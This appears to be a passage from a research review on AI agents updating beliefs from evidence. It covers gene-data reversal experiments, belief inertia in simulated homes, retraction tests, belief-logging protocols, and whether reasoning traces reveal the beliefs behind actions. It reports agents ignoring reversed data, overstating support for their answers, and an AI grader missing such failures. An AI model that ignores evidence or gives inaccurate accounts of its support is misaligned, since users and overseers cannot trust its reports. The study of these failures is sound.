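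Some of the failure to act on missing evidence came from the answer format, which forced the agents to choose a gene or cell type. Zhang and Li repeated the test with an added option for insufficient data. The Claude agents chose it in 57% of the runs where evidence was withdrawn and never with the original data. Credit for the original answer after withdrawal fell from 77% to 31%. Many agents had evidently noticed the gap in the data but could not report it under the first format.

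### When distrusting the data is reasonable

A biologist who saw PAX7 where PECAM1 should be might suspect a labeling error. Suppose that one dataset in 1,000 has these two labels swapped, and that the accepted biology has a one in 100,000 chance of being wrong in just this way. Both would explain the data equally well, so the odds are 100 to 1 in favor of a labeling error. A Bayesian with this prior would keep answering PECAM1 after fully understanding the reversed data. An agent could also take the question of which marker "was used" to be about the original study.

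Sonnet 5 reasoned similarly about RHO, the gene for the light-sensitive pigment in the eye's rod cells. In the edited data, RHO was about 70 times as active in cone cells as in rods. Sonnet 5 concluded that the RHO column was probably mislabeled and answered "rods" based on known biology.

Zhang and Li accept that a scientist might reasonably distrust such data, but doubt that this explains most of their results. In most runs where the agent kept the original answer, it never mentioned a conflict. Agents were also only slightly more likely to follow reversals that looked biologically ordinary, such as a shift in the proportions of cell types (67%). They add that the agents that expressed distrust applied it only to evidence that contradicted the expected answer.

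The result for ordinary-looking reversals is the strongest of these points, since a change in proportions gives little reason to suspect an error. Selective distrust is weaker evidence, because an agent following Bayes' rule would also consider an error more likely when a measurement is surprising. The lack of written objections is weak evidence too, because many agents may have noticed a problem without describing it. They had to rate how well the data supported their answer, and they claimed full support in only 13% of the runs where they kept the original answer after a reversal, compared with 84% of the runs where they followed the reversal.

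Another experiment shows that prior knowledge was a large part of the cause. For ten questions, Zhang and Li replaced the gene names with meaningless codes in both the data and the text. The Claude agents' accuracy without data fell from 87% to 27%, close to chance, but their accuracy with the original data barely changed. With the names hidden, they followed 93% of reversals, up from 58%. The agents could clearly analyze the data, so a lack of skill or a fixed heuristic of ignoring data can't explain most of the earlier failures.

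The agents also had little to recall in four synthetic genetics problems. Their answers were often less precise than required, but they changed when the data was edited about as consistently as they stayed the same when it wasn't. In one problem, Opus 5.5 estimated the difference between two groups as 1.87, and as −1.87 after the researchers swapped the groups.

These results fit a strong prior about named genes, but they don't show whether that prior was too strong. Hiding the names removes both a reasonable suspicion of mislabeling and an unreasonable attachment to the familiar answer. Agents also followed 62% of reversals on questions they had answered correctly without data and 57% on the others, which fits poorly with a competing prior, because a prior should have held them back more on the questions they already knew. An experimenter could test for suspicion of mislabeling by telling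 the agent that a second laboratory had confirmed the labels. An agent that kept its answer because it suspected a labeling error should then follow the data.

### Expectations that outlast an observation

Agents can also ignore observations that they have no good reason to distrust. Wang, Leong and colleagues (2026) call this failure belief inertia in *Seeing Isn't Believing*, a study of language models that do chores in simulated homes described in text. In their opening example, an agent sees a knife on a countertop, writes that it still needs to find a knife and searches elsewhere.

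The researchers collected 100 cases in which an agent's reasoning ignored what it had just observed. To measure its belief, they added a yes-or-no question to the agent's history, such as whether a key was in a box, and compared the scores the model gave to "yes" and "no" as its next word. They subtracted the lean toward "yes" or "no" that the model showed when given the question without any history. They set the sign of the result to be positive when the belief was correct and negative when it was wrong.

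| When they asked | Average belief |
|---|---|
| Before the action | Near zero |
| After the action, before its result | Strongly wrong |
| After the agent observed the result | Slightly less wrong |

The agent had formed the outdated expectation only a moment earlier, when it acted. The observation moved this expectation in the right direction, but not far enough. This looks like conservatism, since a plain statement that the knife is on the countertop should nearly settle where it is. But the researchers had picked cases in which the agent ignored its observation, so the averages describe what happens during the failure, not how often it happens.

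When Wang and colleagues cut the history to the last two turns, 95% of the cases still showed the failure, so the agent had not simply lost the observation in a long history.

They then added a description of the true state of the home to the agents' history. The agents' measured beliefs became correct, and they completed the task much more often. This shows that the agents could act well once they had the right information. It is weaker evidence that the stale belief caused the failure, because the added text may have contained facts that were missing from the observation. An activation intervention, like the one in the flight recommender, could change the belief without adding any text.

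Wang and colleagues' remedy is to have the agent write what it expected, compare this with what it observed and then rewrite a summary of its beliefs. On unfamiliar household tasks, this raised DeepSeek-V3.2's success rate from 47.6% to 49.8%. When asked instead to reflect several times, the model used more text and its success rate was 46.3%. The gain was larger when the researchers trained a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, to follow the procedure. Its success rate was 79.1%, compared with 70.8% after the same kind of training without the procedure.

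### Dropping a conclusion along with one of its reasons

An agent that readily changes its answer may not be weighing the evidence either. *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?* (Park, Lim and Choi, 2026) tested ten open-weight models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. In one task, the model must choose the candidate with priority or, if nobody has it, the one with the highest score. Candidates A, B and C score 7, 9 and 5, and B has priority, so the model chooses B. The user then withdraws the statement that B has priority, but B is still the right choice because it has the highest score.

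In a second version of the task, another candidate has the highest score, so the model should change its answer. All ten models nearly always chose correctly before the withdrawal. Afterward, they were right 93.1% of the time when the answer should change but only 46.7% of the time when it should stay the same.

Qwen3-14B was right in every case that required a change of answer but in only 17% of those that did not. It behaved almost as though it followed a fixed heuristic of dropping any answer that had lost a supporting reason. Llama-3.1-8B was right in 97% and 91% of these cases respectively, as we would expect from a model that considered the remaining evidence. An experimenter who tested only cases that required a change would have missed this difference and rated Qwen3-14B slightly higher.

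Short written reasoning raised the average to 74.5% in cases where the answer should stay the same. In some of the remaining errors, the models misread the withdrawal. They treated a candidate who had lost priority as eliminated and compared only the other two.

Telling five of the models to review the remaining evidence improved their accuracy in these cases by 8.6 percentage points. Training on the task brought all five to nearly 99% or higher, but improved their accuracy on three other reasoning tasks by only 2 to 6 points on average. The models may have learned to handle this kind of problem without learning to reconsider evidence in general.

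Park and colleagues also tested whether the models went back to the original evidence by blocking the last word of the input from drawing on it directly. In the priority task, this lowered accuracy by 12.3 points when the answer should stay the same, but it made little difference in two logic tasks. Neither result settles the question, because information from the evidence can still reach the last word through the words in between.

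In the gene experiments, Zhang and Li withdraw the evidence and check whether the agent changes its answer. Their main score counts any change as a response to the data, although a model might change its answer by reflex. Their stricter score also requires the agent to say that the data cannot settle the question. Haiku 4.5 has the highest main score, 56%, partly because it often switched answers without saying that the data were inconclusive. On the stricter score, every agent drops to between 17% and 28%.

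### Requiring the agent to record its beliefs

A developer can require an agent to state its beliefs as it works. Takahara and Mizoguchi (2026) tested this with GPT-5.5 in *Toward Auditable AI Scientists*. The agent had to work out which crystal structures a fixed simulation model favors for a family of compounds, and why. In three runs, an ordinary planning agent spent 83% of its research steps on tests and none on explicit belief updates.

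Three other runs used a protocol that stores every hypothesis with a probability. The agent can change that probability only by attaching evidence it has certified as sound. It can declare a hypothesis supported at 0.8 or above and refuted at 0.2 or below. In these runs, a belief update followed the evidence 78% of the time.

The planning agent had no place to record a probability, so its zero does not show that its beliefs never changed. Part of the increase also comes from the protocol, which asks for a new probability with each piece of evidence. Whether the evidence ever overturned the agent's initial expectation is more informative. It did in a related task, where the probability of one hypothesis fell from 0.50 to 0.14 and that of another rose from 0.45 to 0.83.

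However, every hypothesis that started above 0.7 ended up supported. Takahara and Mizoguchi suggest that either the agent gave high probabilities only to hypotheses that deserved them, or it did not test the ones it rated highly severely enough. Ten independent hypotheses that each deserved a probability of 0.8 would all turn out to be true only about 11% of the time. The agent also chose its own tests and judged its own evidence, so the researchers propose adding automatic checks or a separate auditor.

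### Whether a written trace shows the belief behind an action

The simulation agent corrected its file path without writing that it had changed its mind, so a trace can leave out a belief that guides an action. It can also contain a correct belief that the agent does not act on. In *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, models playing bandit games often calculated which option was best and then chose another. In the same paper, reinforcement learning on the models' own written reasoning narrowed this gap and made the models explore more.

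An agent's earlier writing can still influence what it does next. Ríos-García and colleagues started new runs by replaying most of an earlier one. In two of the discovery tasks, identifying ions and working out molecular structures, replaying all but the last one or two steps of a failed run cut the success rate to 12% or less. This fits the idea that earlier mistakes in reasoning anchor the agent. But the replay also repeated the tool calls, so the agent could inherit a used-up chemical sample as well as a mistaken hypothesis. Replaying the tool calls without the written reasoning would help separate the two effects.

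Wang and colleagues checked their belief measure against the agent's next written thought in 100 cases. The measure agreed with 96% of the thoughts that implied "no" and 92% of those that implied "yes". This is good evidence that the measure and the thoughts reflect the same information. It does not show that this information determines the agent's action, because both consist of what the model would write.

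A reader can miss relevant information even when the trace contains it. Zhang and Li gave Claude Opus 5.5 the original answer key and had it grade other agents' traces. After a reversal, runs that followed the data outscored runs that didn't in only about 12% of comparisons. They then told the grader that matching the key was not enough and that it should mark down answers the agent's own analysis did not support. The figure rose to about 83% on the same traces.

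A developer can test a reason given in an agent's trace by changing the evidence for it and rerunning the agent. If the answer changes as it should, the evidence probably mattered. If the answer stays the same, the agent may have ignored the evidence, or it may have had a second good reason, just as candidate B still had the highest score after losing priority. The developer would have to change both pieces of evidence to find out.
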